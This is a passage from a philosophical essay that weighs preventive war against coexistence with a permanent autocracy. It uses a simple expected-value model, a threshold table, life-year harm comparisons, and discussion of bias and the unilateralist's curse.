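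Permanence therefore removes much of the reason for Russell's preference, but not all of it, because life under a tyranny probably still has some value. Most people who live in dictatorships still want to live, and they fall in love, raise children and enjoy music. A permanent tyranny would usually be better than extinction if its subjects had lives like that, but it could be worse if the ruler used advanced technology to create suffering on a vast scale.

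In a divided world, however, much of humanity would already be free and could remain so without attacking anyone, so the free powers would not have to choose between world tyranny and extinction. They could keep developing medicine, art and better institutions, and might one day find a peaceful way to change the autocracy. Permanent rule over one great power would destroy only part of the future, which makes starting a war harder to justify than resisting a conquest of the whole world. Hook was defending the willingness to resist, so his argument gives little support to a free country that wants to strike first.

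### A rough comparison of war and coexistence

Let the value of the future be 1 if the autocracy disappears without a disaster. Let a be the share of that value lost because the world stays divided, and let h be the chance that coexistence later ends in catastrophe. Coexistence is then worth

(1 − h)(1 − a).

Let s be the chance that war removes the autocracy without disaster. If every other result of the war is worth nothing, the war is worth s, and it is better than coexistence only if

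s > (1 − h)(1 − a).

If a is 0.4 and h is 0.2, coexistence is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so a war would need more than a 48 percent chance of success. The table shows how that minimum changes.

| Share of value lost in a divided world (a) | Catastrophe chance (h) = 0.1 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 72% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 54% | 48% | 30% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 16% | 10% | 2% |

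The value of a depends on how much of the world the autocracy controls and how bad life there is. If it controls 40 percent of everything and life there is worth nothing, a is 0.4. If life there is half as good as elsewhere, a is 0.2. If life there is as bad as life elsewhere is good, the future is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a is 0.8. A free government therefore needs to know what life in the autocracy is like, which the autocracy's secrecy would make hard to find out. The value of a could also rise if the autocracy's share grew, or if endless military competition made the free countries poorer or less free.

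A high chance of war does not by itself make h high. Suppose that the rivalry is 90 percent likely to end in war, and that such a war would have a 4 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. War then adds only 3.6 percentage points to h. Most of h might come from the autocrat taking over the world or from an AI disaster. Someone who wants to fight now because they think war is inevitable also has to show that a later war would be much worse, or that the free powers would be much more likely to lose it. Both are possible if weapons keep improving or the autocracy is growing faster than the free powers.

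Counting every failed war as worthless is too pessimistic, though. Many wars would leave the autocracy in place and most of humanity alive. Suppose a war has a 20 percent chance of success, a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction, permanent collapse or rule by the autocrat over the whole world, and a 70 percent chance of eventually returning to a divided world worth 0.48. The war is then worth

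0.2 + 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.536.

The war now looks slightly better than coexistence, despite its low chance of success. But a victory might be worth less than 1, because the free powers could misuse their new dominance or lose control of their AI. If the world after a victory is worth 0.8, the war is worth 0.496, almost the same as coexistence. Nobody can check these guesses, and small changes in them could reverse the answer.

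If the autocrat attacks first, the free powers have to choose between resisting and surrendering. Suppose his permanent rule over the whole world would be worth 0.1, and successful resistance would preserve a divided world worth 0.48. Resisting is then better than surrendering if it has more than about a 21 percent chance of working, even if failure is worth nothing. It could therefore make sense to resist an autocrat who isn't bad enough to justify attacking him first. In this respect, the case of a permanent autocracy supports Hook's side of the old argument.

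A threat to resist is also different from a decision to retaliate after resistance has failed. Kavka is best known for the problem that it might be right to threaten terrible retaliation to prevent an attack, yet wrong to retaliate once the attack has happened. Destroying the autocracy's cities after losing the war would mostly kill people who had no say in what their ruler did.

### Why the calculation could mislead

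In the calculation where a failed war can lead back to a divided world, a war that killed 3 billion people would count as no loss if their neighbours' grandchildren rebuilt everything. This is a serious flaw, because those people's claim not to be killed does not depend on what happens centuries later. Many of the dead would be the autocrat's subjects, whom the free powers meant to rescue, and others would starve in neutral countries. The autocrat violates his subjects' rights too, but most moral traditions put stricter limits on killing innocent people than on failing to save them. Even people who permit wars of liberation usually require a reasonable chance of success and harm in proportion to the goal.

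One way to compare the two harms is to count only the war's deaths and the suffering of people under the regime. If a war killed 5 billion people who would each have lived another 40 years, it would destroy 200 billion years of life. Suppose the autocracy has 1.5 billion subjects and makes each year of their lives half as good as it would be in freedom. Each year of its rule would then do as much harm as the loss of 0.75 billion years of life, and it would have to last about 267 years to do as much harm as the war. If there were no nuclear winter and the war killed only 360 million people, it would have to last about 19 years. If the war had only a one in four chance of ending the regime, the autocracy would have to last about 1,070 or 77 years for the war to prevent as much harm, on average, as it caused. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the dispute over soot, even if nuclear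 winter would not cause extinction.

Governments would also have no reliable estimates of a, h or s, and averaging wild guesses or adding decimal places wouldn't make them reliable. The National Academies found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, even without trying to predict who would win or how an AI regime would develop. One reasonable response is to prefer the choice that leaves more options open. That favors waiting, because the free powers can still start a war later if they learn that coexistence is hopeless, but they can't undo one. This reason for waiting becomes much weaker if the autocracy is about to gain a decisive advantage, because waiting would then close options too.

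Leaders would also tend to favour their own side in these estimates. A government that wanted a war could exaggerate the autocracy's cruelty and its own chance of victory. One that feared a war could understate both and call surrender prudence. The autocrat could make a similar calculation, treating the free societies as the evil he had to remove. If only the most optimistic governments choose war, wars will tend to begin where someone has overestimated the chance of success.

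This problem grows with the number of countries that can act alone. If five free powers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a war is worthwhile, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The free powers could reduce it by agreeing that none would attack without the others' consent. They could also ask people who would gain nothing from the war to estimate its costs, including people from neutral countries where it might cause starvation.
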